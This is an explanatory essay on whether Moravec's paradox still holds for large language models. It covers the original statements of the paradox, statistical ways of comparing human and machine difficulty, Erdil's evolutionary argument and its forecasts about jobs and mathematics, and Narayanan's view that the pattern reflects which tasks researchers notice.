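# Whether Moravec's paradox survives large language models

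## What Moravec claimed and how difficulty is measured

Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills people find effortless, such as recognising a cup or walking across a room, are hard to build into machines, while skills people find demanding, such as chess or algebra, are easy. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set it out in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made much the same observation around that time, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later stated it most briefly.

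The programs and robots of the period fitted the description well. Large language models fit it less obviously. They pass medical exams, which are hard for people, but they also hold ordinary conversations, which are easy. Whether the paradox survives them depends on what Moravec and the others claimed and on what "hard" means for a person and for a machine, both of which are difficult to state precisely.

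### The original statements and the machines behind them

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that matching "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement was difficult or impossible. He argued that seeing and moving are far older than abstract thought, so natural selection has had longer to perfect them.

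One machine Moravec had in mind was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which ran on an IBM 704, adjusted its own rules for scoring a position and beat the Connecticut champion (Moravec, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, 1998). By 1965 other programs could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems. Researchers then connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers, and progress slowed badly. The early hand-eye systems worked only with bright blocks on a dark tabletop. With luck, they could find and grab a block, using computers more powerful than those that had handled chess and calculus (Moravec, *Robots That Rove*, 1984).

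Two mobile robots show the contrast more clearly. Shakey, which the research institute SRI built around 1970, got its plans from a program called STRIPS. STRIPS built plans from sequences of primitive actions, each with preconditions and effects, and could replan when something went wrong. It could plan for the robot to push a ramp up to a platform, drive up and push a block off. In 1984 Moravec still considered it unmatched. Shakey's vision system took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene with clean walls. The Stanford Cart, built for perception rather than planning, moved one metre at a time and computed for about fifteen minutes before each move. It took five hours to cross a large room, and its batteries lasted only that long.

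Chess gives perhaps the cleanest comparison, because it involves both choosing moves and physically moving the pieces. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec pointed to two Carnegie Mellon computers that ranked among the world's top hundred players as long as someone typed in the moves. The machines then available to pick up and move the pieces were complex and unreliable.

Minsky made the same point from work on a different robot. In the late 1960s, he and Seymour Papert tried to make a mechanical hand and a television camera build towers from children's blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky recalls that this took several years and hundreds of small programs, and that many everyday problems were more complicated than the puzzles and games adults think of as hard. One such problem was stopping the robot from reusing blocks already in the tower.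 A better camera or hand would not have prevented this failure of planning and common sense, so Minsky's version is broader than Moravec's sentence about perception and mobility.

Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, went further and argued that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are all rather simple once a creature can move around in a changing world and sense it well enough to survive. Brooks's own robots complicate this claim slightly, because they show that some movement takes little computation. Tom and Jerry were toy cars whose entire control program fitted on a single chip of 256 logic gates. They could wander, dodge obstacles and follow moving objects, but nobody could build a robot with the full competence of an animal.

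In *The Language Instinct* (1994), Pinker summarized the lesson of AI research as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". This is the most quotable version of Moravec's claim but also the least precise, since it names no tasks.

Brooks and Moravec drew the line between easy and hard abilities in different places. Brooks counted language among the simple things. Moravec, in 1998, put "social interaction" among the very last human abilities that machines would reach. Their disagreement makes language models awkward to place, because a conversation involves both language and social interaction.

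### Three claims under one name

Taken literally, Pinker's line means that the harder a task is for people, the easier it tends to be for machines. This is a negative correlation, or an inversion.

A rank correlation measures it. List the tasks, rank them from easiest to hardest for people, rank them again for machines, and compare the two rankings. The usual version is Spearman's, which for n tasks without ties is

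rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a task's two ranks. It equals +1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and sits near 0 when they are unrelated.

People also use "Moravec's paradox" for the claim that the correlation between human difficulty and machine difficulty is about zero. Some evidence supports this in particular settings. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled results on language models that grade short written answers. The models did not reliably grade worse on items where human graders disagreed with each other.

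A third, milder claim is that what is hard for people is mostly hard for machines too, with striking exceptions. Results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems with human difficulty labels from 1 to 5, fit this claim. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that the typical difficulty for models rose with the human label, except at level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra.

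It matters a good deal which of these one believes. Under an inversion, a forecaster should expect machines to master the most demanding human work first. If the correlation is zero, human difficulty is useless for forecasting, and if it is positive, human difficulty is a decent rough guide that will now and then be badly wrong. Anecdotes cannot settle the matter. A model that solves a hard integral and then miscounts the letters in a word is compatible with all three claims, because each of them allows individual cases of that kind. (Some critics doubt that there is any pattern to explain once one counts the tasks that nobody remarks on.)

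Spearman's measure compares only the order of two lists. Li, Chen and colleagues chose it for *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) because it ignores differences of scale and can handle both continuous scores and labels such as easy, medium and hard. Its main weakness is that two lists can have the same order but very different levels. If people fail three questions 40, 60 and 80% of the time and a machine fails them 2, 5 and 10% of the time, the correlation is a perfect +1, even though the machine is far better on every question.

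### Hard for whom, and by what measure

Human difficulty can mean the share of people who fail, the time a task takes, the effort it seems to require, or how much people differ on it. These measures often rank tasks differently. For example, folding a basket of laundry takes ten minutes, compared with five seconds for an obscure trivia question, but almost everybody fails the trivia question and almost nobody fails to fold the laundry.

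Felt effort is probably the worst of these measures, but most statements of the paradox use it. Minsky warned against trusting offhand judgments about which of our abilities are simple, because we notice the mental processes that work badly and overlook the ones that work flawlessly. Expert judgment has problems too. *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (2025) compared professors' guesses with the share of students who answered each question correctly, and found that NLP methods may do better. Yet expert labels are common in AI research. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) notes that widely used test sets take their difficulty labels from human judgment, and that these labels mainly capture what people perceive as difficult.

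Failure rates are a better measure, but they depend on who takes the test. In the medical licensing data that Li and colleagues used, more than 300 medical students answered each question. If 40% of medical students get a question wrong, nearly everyone else would get it wrong too. Comparing that 40% with ordinary adults' failure rate at loading a dishwasher mixes two different populations.

Whether machines and people find the same questions hard can depend on how human difficulty is measured. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the recorded answers of thousands of language models to work out which questions were hardest for them, then compared the result with several stand-ins for human difficulty. On a set of competition mathematics problems, machine difficulty had a correlation of 0.56 with the length of the correct answer but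 −0.08 with the number of reasoning steps, for the same problems and models. On grade-school word problems, the correlation with the number of steps was 0.49, and on a broad multi-subject exam, the correlation with answer length was −0.28. Depending on which figure was reported, human and machine difficulty could appear positively related, almost unrelated or negatively related. None of these stand-ins measures how often people fail, and answer length in particular seems a poor proxy for what people find hard.

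The difficulty of a task for machines can be measured as the failure rate across a set of models at one date, but the choice of models can change which tasks rank as harder. Li and colleagues gave the same exams to 21 models. Llama2-7B, a small and fairly old one, answered 71% of the medical licensing questions correctly and 23% of the mathematics questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. For OpenAI's o4-mini the order was reversed, with 78% on medicine and 91% on mathematics. QwQ-32B scored 95% on both.

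Saturated questions, which nearly all models answer correctly, further complicate measurement because they no longer separate easy from hard. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 90% of models, and by that standard about three quarters of the medical questions were saturated. The correlation between human and machine difficulty on that exam was only 0.13, but this is not strong evidence that human difficulty is irrelevant to models, because machine difficulty varied so little across the questions.

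### Failure rates today and the order of arrival

Moravec's 1998 essay predicts the order of arrival, meaning the sequence in which machines first perform different tasks reliably, whereas a failure rate measures performance at one point in time. The essay describes human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. It compares computer performance to a flood that had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, had now reached the foothills, and at the current rate would cover the peaks within another half century. The predicted sequence could be right even if the dates are wrong.

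Ranking tasks by a model's current scores can give a different result from ranking them by when machines became competent at them, because once machines have mastered two tasks, the scores no longer show which came first. QwQ-32B's equal scores in medicine and school mathematics suggest that the two are equally hard for models, while Llama2-7B's scores suggest that competence in medicine came first. The two models differ in size as well as age, so this comparison is more an illustration than a dated history.

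Arrival dates also have a weakness, because they depend on how reliably a machine must perform a skill before it counts. Hand-eye systems occasionally grabbed blocks from about 1965, not long after Samuel's program had learned to play good checkers. If one success were enough, the two skills would have arrived within a decade of each other. The gap that impressed Moravec appears when the robot must succeed nearly every time, in an ordinary room, at a useful speed.

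### The Rasch model

Raw failure rates mix two things together: how hard the questions are and how good the test-takers are. If weak models happened to answer one set of questions and strong models another, the first set would look harder than it is. The Rasch model, which the statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 and which educational testing still uses, separates the two. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale, and predicts

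P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. One unit of extra ability raises it to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each language model and a column for each question. Li and colleagues, Kordi and colleagues, and *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) all fit this statistical model to language models.

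The difficulty estimates appear to hold for models that weren't used to compute them. Kordi and colleagues sorted questions into ten bins from easiest to hardest and tested Qwen3, a family of models left out of the fitting. Accuracy fell steadily from bin to bin. But fitting a statistical model may make little difference to how well the estimates match human ratings. *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical problems, fitted a related model to the answers of 35 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.34 with human-rated difficulty. Plain error rates gave a similar figure.

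The Rasch model gives each question a single difficulty, so the order from easy to hard is the same for every test-taker. If toddlers and chess computers are put into one Rasch model, it cannot represent the inversion in Moravec's paradox, because whatever is easier for the toddler must also be easier for the computer. The sensible procedure is to estimate difficulty separately for people and machines and then compare the two orders, as Li and colleagues do. But separate estimates may not share a scale. Kordi and colleagues estimate difficulties separately for each dataset, so a difficulty of 1 in mathematics may not mean the same thing as a difficulty of 1 in science. Such estimates can show which questions are harder within a field, but not which field is harder.

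### Why the answer can change when tasks are pooled

The difference between comparing tasks within a field and comparing fields is easy to miss, and it can reverse the sign of the result. Take three exam questions and three household tasks with the following invented failure rates:

| Task | Human error | Machine error | Human rank | Machine rank | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question A | 40% | 2% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
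| Exam question B | 60% | 5% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Exam question C | 80% | 10% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Household task A | 1% | 30% | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Household task B | 2% | 50% | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Household task C | 4% | 70% | 3 | 6 | −3 |

The exam questions fall in the same order whether they are ranked by how often people fail them or by how often the machine does, so the rank correlation within that group is +1. It is also +1 within the household tasks.

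When all six tasks are ranked together, as in the table, each task's rank for people is three places away from its rank for the machine. The squared differences add up to 54, and the formula gives 1 − (6 × 54) / (6 × 35), or about −0.54. The result is negative because most pairs of tasks are in the opposite order for people and the machine. This is true of the nine pairs, out of fifteen, that match an exam question with a household task. In the six pairs that stay within a group, the same task is harder for both.

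Moravec's 1988 sentence is about those nine pairs. It compares adult tests with infant skills and does not predict whether harder test questions are harder for computers. A positive correlation between human and model difficulty within an exam therefore does not refute it, and a robot that fumbles a cup does not show that models find hard exam questions easy. The correlation may also vary between exams. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models preserved much of the human order of difficulty, though how much differed widely between subjects and tests.

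The pooled figure also depends on how many tasks of each kind someone chose to include. With nine exam questions and one household task, arranged in the same pattern, the correlation would be about +0.45. It would change only because the list had fewer household tasks, since the people and the machines would be the same and the remaining household task would be just as far out of line as before.

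## The view that evolution makes easy human skills hard for machines

Moravec thought natural selection explained why machines mastered algebra before they could cross a room. Selection worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but had almost no time to work on abstract thought, so human brains are far better at seeing and moving than at abstract thought. People are therefore weak competition for machines at algebra. In December 2024 Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, updated this argument for language models and used it to forecast which jobs AI would take over first.

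### Moravec's argument

Moravec's argument starts from how long each human ability has had to develop. In 1984 he gave the senses and muscle control about a billion years, common sense about a million, and deep thinking only a few thousand, and he called deep thinking "little more than a parlor trick". In the 1988 and 1991 versions he raised the figure for abstract thought to up to 100,000 years, which still makes it thousands of times younger than sight.

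The next premise is that selection organises the brain efficiently for whatever survival has long depended on. A new skill has to use neurons arranged for other purposes. In Moravec's example, about a thousand neurons, one hundred-millionth of the brain's total, could add a thousand numbers per second if wired together as an adding machine. A whole brain wired this way would have been 100,000 times faster than a 1984 computer. People add slowly because nothing in their ancestors' lives rewarded such wiring.

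Chess gave Moravec a rough figure for this inefficiency in 1998. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had just beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec's estimate for the whole brain was 100 million MIPS, scaled up from the computing needed to imitate the retina. Since the two players were nearly equal, Kasparov's brain was apparently working on chess at about one thirtieth of its capacity. (This is a bit circular, because Moravec also used the match to support the 100 million figure.)

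So a computer needs far less power to match people at an evolutionarily new skill than at an old one, and improving computers will reach the new skills first. In 1991 Moravec estimated that average computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about level with them in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world. *Mind Children* says that at perceiving and moving we are "so good that we make the difficult look easy". People misjudge how hard these skills are because nearly everyone can see and walk, and so can most animals.

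In this form the argument is mostly about hardware, and that hardware now exists. Moravec's 100 million MIPS is 10^14 instructions per second. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, puts the brain at 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second and notes that a single H100, a chip common in AI data centres, has similar raw power. Robots did not catch up with human movement around the time such chips went on sale, as they should have if computing power had been the only obstacle. Erdil looks for the explanation in the brain's algorithms.

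### Erdil's version

Erdil begins with the size of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. At one byte each, storing their strengths would take about 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, and much of that is shared with plants. So the genome is too small to describe the finished brain. On this account, it has room for the layout, the learning rules and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

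The cost of that training is easy to estimate. A person lives for roughly a billion seconds before the age of 30, so

(10^14 to 10^16 operations per second) × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 to 10^25 operations.

AI companies already train models with this much computation. Erdil wrote in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (March 2025) that training runs first exceeded 10^24 operations about two years earlier. Leading models also train on far more data than a person could take in over a lifetime. Epoch AI attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. Erdil concludes that if AI systems match or exceed the brain in computing power and data but still can't do everything people do, the brain must have better algorithms.

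The brain can't have better algorithms for everything, because even a mid-sized language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer questions about them. Erdil expects the brain to have an advantage in skills that are old and where doing better greatly improved survival and reproduction. Both conditions matter because selection is slow. Even when antibiotic resistance greatly benefits bacteria in a laboratory, it can take hundreds of generations to spread. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but abstract reasoning is too new to meet the first.

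AI should master a task earlier if natural selection has worked on it less, and also if machines can train on far more examples of it than a person ever sees. Language is fairly new in evolutionary terms and text is plentiful, so Erdil isn't surprised that fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots.

The weakest step is probably the claim about data. The deduction works by elimination, so it requires machines to have at least as much data as people for the skills in question. They have far more text, but it is much less clear that any robot has trained on as much experience of handling objects as a child's eyes and hands collect, and Erdil claims parity only "on most tasks". If robots have had less, a shortage of data could explain why they lag, and there would be no need to assume that the brain has better algorithms.

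Erdil also estimated the chance of finding the missing algorithm by 2030. Thermodynamics implies that evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find the brain's learning procedure, and AI researchers have used perhaps 10^30 so far. If the computing needed is equally likely to fall within any of the fifteen factors of ten between those numbers, and total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3 in 15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model. The estimate is rough, and much of the argument depends on how long the search will take, which nobody knows.

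### How much skill a genome can carry

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) starts from the same mismatch but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Specifying one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so specifying 100 trillion connections takes about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly half a million times what the genome can hold. Yet a colt walks within hours of birth, spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their biological parents. Zador infers that most animal behaviour is innate and that the genome stores it compactly as rules for wiring.

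Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues at Zador's laboratory later tested whether such compression can work in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a much smaller network, the "genome", to generate the large network's connection strengths. With a genome 322 times smaller than the large network, the generated network read 94% of digits correctly without further training, compared with 98% for the fully trained original and 10% for guessing. With a genome 1,038 times smaller, the figure was 79%. The experiment shows that a small genome can encode some skill, but not how much of human skill our own genome encodes, because digits are simple and a human brain would need compression hundreds of times greater.

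Erdil's essay allows for instincts, so the disagreement is one of degree, but it affects estimates of how much computation a skill took to learn. If a colt's walking comes mostly from its genome, the learning happened over millions of generations, and a lifetime's 10^23 to 10^25 operations leave out most of it. Moravec's conclusion would still hold, and might be stronger, because old skills would then embody far more computation than anyone has used on a robot. Erdil's claim that AI has already matched the brain's training compute would be weaker.

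### Why skills with little variation feel easy

Nobody can observe how strongly selection acted on a skill in the distant past, so Erdil proposes using the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training as a proxy. Long, strong selection should have brought nearly everyone close to the same high level. Erdil doesn't expect genetic differences to make one person's metabolism ten times more efficient than another's, but thinks productivity in mathematical research could easily differ that much.

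This would also explain why the paradox surprises people. We judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of ordinary ones, or ahead of us, so chess looks harder than talking, which looks harder than controlling our muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse, so AI should take over a task earlier when the gap between median and best performers is wider.

Stuart Buck, commenting on a repost of Erdil's essay, offered the simpler explanation that walking and talking seem easy because we've forgotten the years we spent learning them. This is probably part of why the skills feel easy, but it does not explain why machines were slow to acquire them. Another commenter replied that an easy skill is one that nearly everybody masters given a normal upbringing, however much effort it takes.

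Buck then pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whose movements almost nobody could match with any amount of practice. The reply was that gymnastics and basketball are recent inventions, while walking and running are old. The fastest marathon took about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. An ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as long to think would still not beat a top player.

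The marathon comparison is weak evidence, because finishing times and chess results have no common scale, and a gap can look large or small depending on the measure. Some of the uniformity in walking may also come from practice, since every adult has walked for decades and hardly anyone has practised mathematics for as long. Other tasks vary little because they have a low ceiling. Most people copy numbers into a spreadsheet about equally well, for example, but that uniformity has nothing to do with evolution, and the task is trivial for computers.

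### Old skills that arrived early

Erdil first criticized Moravec on the grounds that a skill's age alone can wrongly predict how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that communicating well brings little advantage when the rest of the species communicates badly, so selection for it was weak until human culture began to develop rapidly.

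This may be right, but it shows how much freedom the theory has. Whenever machines turn out to be good at an old skill, someone can argue that selection on it must have been weak. The only protection is to rate selection pressure before seeing how the machines do, and nobody has an agreed way of rating it. (*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* makes a broader case against the evolutionary story.)

Vision is a harder case for the theory, because nobody doubts that selection on it was strong. By Erdil's account, in the 2010s programs matched people at outlining the cats in a photograph. They did so years before AI produced important new mathematics, although sight is thousands of times older than mathematics. Erdil can appeal to the data half of the theory, since photographs are plentiful. But that would mean data outweighed hundreds of millions of years of selection, at least for this task.

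### Scoring 19,000 work tasks

Jacob Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's reasoning to the whole American labour market. The raw material was O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes more than 900 occupations through about 19,000 tasks. Three language models (OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) gave each task 0, 1 or 2 points on four factors, with 2 meaning easiest to automate:

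- Performance variance: how much equally trained workers differ. Drawing blood scores 0 and devising trading strategies scores 2.
- Data abundance: how many digital examples exist. Adjusting machinery by feel scores 0 and debugging software scores 2.
- Tacit knowledge: how much the task depends on experience that people can't easily put into words. Tasks that need a lot of it score 0.
- Algorithmic efficiency gap: how far the brain's built-in methods outdo a neural network's. Repairing plumbing scores 0 and writing software documentation scores 2.

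Schaal averaged across the four factors and the three models, giving an occupation's core tasks double weight. Online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers and market research analysts scored as most exposed. Riggers, power-line installers, quarry rock splitters and oil-field labourers were among the least exposed. By broad category, management, STEM and the sciences ranked highest, and maintenance, agriculture and construction lowest.

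The index has a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier one by Eloundou and colleagues, which estimated whether GPT-4 could halve the time a task takes. Schaal reads this as support for the method. It is weaker support than it looks, because language models did the scoring in both cases and may share the same opinions about jobs. (Eloundou and colleagues did find that human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4.)

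The agreement with Erdil's forecasts is even weaker evidence, because a model that follows Schaal's instructions will rank programmers as easier to automate than plumbers whether or not the theory is true. Schaal told the models that high variance suggests a task that evolution has not optimised and that may be easier to systematise. The instructions also gave plumbing as an example of a task that resists automation, and debugging as an example of one with abundant data. Schaal acknowledges that such examples may have anchored the scores.

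The scoring also has smaller problems. Gemini successfully scored only about 60% of the tasks and rated almost any job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed, which probably explains why pharmacy technicians ranked in the top five. Its scores correlated at 0.60 with o4-mini's, while o4-mini's and Claude's correlated at 0.81. The instructions for the algorithmic gap also list "creative synthesis" among the brain's strengths, which would make research mathematics look hard to automate, even though Erdil expected it to be among the first things automated.

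Schaal regressed each factor on Eloundou's index and eight older measures. Performance variance, the factor meant to capture evolution, had the smallest coefficient on Eloundou's index, at 0.18, compared with 0.74 for data abundance and 1.06 for the algorithmic gap. So judgments about what GPT-4 could speed up were more strongly related to data and physical work than to how much workers differ in performance.

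### Mathematics before plumbing

Erdil's essay made testable predictions. Erdil expected the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science to be among the first tasks automated, along with software engineering, art that needs no physical skill and parts of senior management. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would take longer to automate.

AI improved quickly at mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the tipping point to July 2025, seven months after the essay, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* pointed to significant research results that AI had produced autonomously.

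On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model mostly proved or disproved general statements by argument. For comparison, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website tracking the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős marked 111 as newly solved in the twenty months to August 2025, and that people had solved some of them years earlier.

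Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, on 20 November. The blogger djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Meanwhile, plumbers and surgeons still do their own work, despite any progress robots have made in factories.

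So Erdil got this part of the order right, and the case is striking because the best mathematicians had failed to solve these problems. But OpenAI's model got results on only 372 of the about 4,000 problems it attempted, or roughly 9%, and proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's work. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects practical uses to come once people, or AI models, have understood the new ideas and applied them. Erdil's forecast, however, was specifically about abstract reasoning, which AI now does.

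The results cannot show that evolution was the reason. Computers can check proofs, which makes mathematics unusually good material for training, so someone who had never thought about natural selection could have made the same forecast. Separating the two explanations would require testing a skill that is new in evolutionary terms but has little training data and no quick way to check results, such as running a large company. Erdil put management on the early list but expected a severe shortage of data there.

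Language models also undermine Moravec's view of how machines would become intelligent. He argued in *Mind Children* that reasoning is effective only because much older knowledge of seeing and moving supports it, and in 1984 he thought the surest route to intelligence was to build mobile robots and work up from there. Zador similarly expected language and reason to be fairly easy once machines had the abilities of a mouse. Language models reached research mathematics without first gaining those abilities. They may have picked up some of the supporting knowledge from text, but they clearly didn't need to move around to get it.

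### Erdil's timelines

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published in April 2025, Erdil gave a median estimate of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. Erdil also gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. These estimates predate the 2026 mathematics results.

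Moravec's paradox is one reason for the caution. Erdil estimated in 2025 that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own to reach a goal. As AI moves on to tasks that brains do well, its advantage in speed and cost should shrink.

Mathematics has not followed that trend so far. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each of OpenAI's results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Even if every failed attempt cost as much, the total would be $1,100 to $11,000 per problem, which is cheap for questions that had occupied specialists for years. The evolutionary view can accommodate this, because mathematics is new in evolutionary terms, however recently machines learned it. But if the view is right, the shrinking advantage has to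 appear in agentic and physical work.

Erdil also became more doubtful that AI research would be automated early. The 2024 essay listed the field's abstract reasoning among the tasks to be automated early, but the 2025 essay argued that a researcher's whole job is messy and shouldn't be much easier to automate than remote work in general. The two claims are compatible, but they make the theory less informative about whole jobs than about the tasks within them.

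### What the view predicts

On this view, machines should do well on exams overall, because exams test skills that are recent in evolutionary terms. Erdil thinks human and machine difficulty are correlated but that selection hides the correlation. It should reappear within a single exam, where all the questions draw on similarly new skills, so models should mostly fail the questions that people fail rather than find the hardest ones easiest.

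On this view, robots should master physical skills late, and the oldest ones last. Walking on legs is far older than using tools, so if age were all that mattered, robots would be able to use a screwdriver before they could run over rough ground. Erdil groups all physical skills together and does not predict this order, but anyone who takes seriously when each skill evolved probably should.

Deception is harder to place, and neither Moravec nor Erdil made a forecast about it. Lying in words can't be older than language, while reading a rival's intentions face to face is presumably much older and mattered a good deal for survival. The view therefore suggests that machines will learn written deception early, along with fluent conversation, and live social manipulation much later, but a different guess about past selection would change the order.

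Planning similarly includes both new and old skills. Drawing up a corporate strategy is new in evolutionary terms, and people differ enormously in how well they do it, so machines should learn it early. Getting through an ordinary day requires noticing when something has gone wrong and adjusting, an ability as old as foraging animals. Epoch AI's summary of a podcast with Erdil lists agency and common sense as practical skills that remained difficult for AI despite its advances in reasoning. If this division is right, AI systems should write good long plans some time before they can reliably carry them out.

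## The view that the pattern comes from which tasks researchers notice

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that Moravec's paradox describes a real pattern for evolution to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from January 2026, Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find interesting.

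"Nobody" is slightly too strong. Li and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues had both compared difficulty for humans and machines in 2025, but only on exam-style questions. Nobody had made the comparison for a broad range of tasks.

### Narayanan's case

A test would take a sample of tasks, work out how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. Narayanan's objection is that the answer depends on the sample, and that AI researchers draw theirs from only two of the four possible combinations. These are his examples:

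| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Tic-tac-toe, judging how bright an image is | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both humans and computers, and give them little thought. Tasks that are hard for both attract little serious work because nobody makes progress on them. Soccer interests researchers because people show that it can be done, and web search interests them because automating it saves so much labour. Anyone who looks only at tasks like soccer and web search will find a strong negative correlation between difficulty for humans and difficulty for computers, whatever the other tasks are like.

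Some of the examples are doubtful. Narayanan counts the problems that computer scientists call NP-complete among those hard for both people and AI, but "hard" there refers to the worst cases as a problem grows. One such problem is finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. Software can do this for thousands of cities, which no person could do by hand. One reader of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published the essay, objected that soccer is difficult to learn, that web search is merely slow and boring for anyone who can read, and that the essay uses "hard" for several different things.

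Another reader replied that nobody meant the paradox to cover every task, and that it was only the irony that a simple computer can play chess but can't fill a dishwasher. This narrower claim is close to what Moravec wrote in 1988, and a survey of all tasks would not refute it.

Narayanan also calls the evolutionary explanation "highly dubious" and complains that AI researchers theorise about brains without a background in neuroscience or evolutionary biology. Their background has little bearing on whether they are right. Narayanan's better objection is that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill. Moravec's example of machine reasoning was STRIPS, and programs like it work only where someone has specified all the rules. Reasoning about ordinary situations takes common sense, which believers in the paradox say is hard for machines. If they are right, most reasoning is hard for machines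 too. Narayanan offers this as speculation, and the essay has no evidence about brains either way.

### Memorable cases

Some users of internet forums make a similar argument based on the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In their view, people tend to forget that children and computers can both add single digits, or that both struggle to forecast geopolitics, but they remember a computer that beats grandmasters and can't pick up the chess pieces. Because this bias is in memory rather than research priorities, it would also affect people who have never worked in AI.

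According to the forum argument, how hard a task is for people is more or less unrelated to how hard it is for machines. Narayanan should probably conclude instead that the two are positively correlated, since he says there are "endless" tasks that are similarly hard or easy for both.

One reply to the forum argument gives a reason to expect many disagreements between what people and machines find hard, even without bias in which tasks researchers notice. Suppose the difficulty of each kind of task runs from 0 to 10, with each step much harder than the last. People might find recognising objects easy at level 8 and difficult at level 9, but find manipulating symbols easy at 0.5 and very difficult at 1.5. A machine that reaches level 5 at both could then do all the symbol tasks that people find hard and none of the recognition tasks that they find easy. Within each kind, tasks that are harder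 for people would still be harder for machines, but Moravec's contrast would appear between the two kinds even if researchers ignored no tasks.

### What Newell called a myth

Allen Newell, who helped write some of the first AI programs, objected to the idea five years before *Mind Children*. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), he wrote that "a myth grew up" in the field's first decade that higher reasoning is relatively easy to automate, while the abilities people share with other animals and use automatically, such as recognition, are very difficult.

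Newell traced the pattern to a split between two groups of researchers. One group described intelligence with continuous quantities, as physicists describe nature, and concentrated on recognising letters, speech and images. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early neural network, was typical of their work. The other group, which became the AI community, wrote programs that manipulated symbols and concentrated on games, theorems and puzzles. Each group worked on the tasks that its kind of system could approach most easily.

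AI researchers thought the recognition tasks were intellectually shallow, and Newell says the myth grew up "just because of that". He doesn't explain the connection, but presumably AI researchers saw their own programs succeed at tasks that looked deep while pattern recognition researchers struggled with tasks that looked trivial. By 1971 the two fields were so far apart that AI's international conference decided to stop accepting papers purely about pattern recognition.

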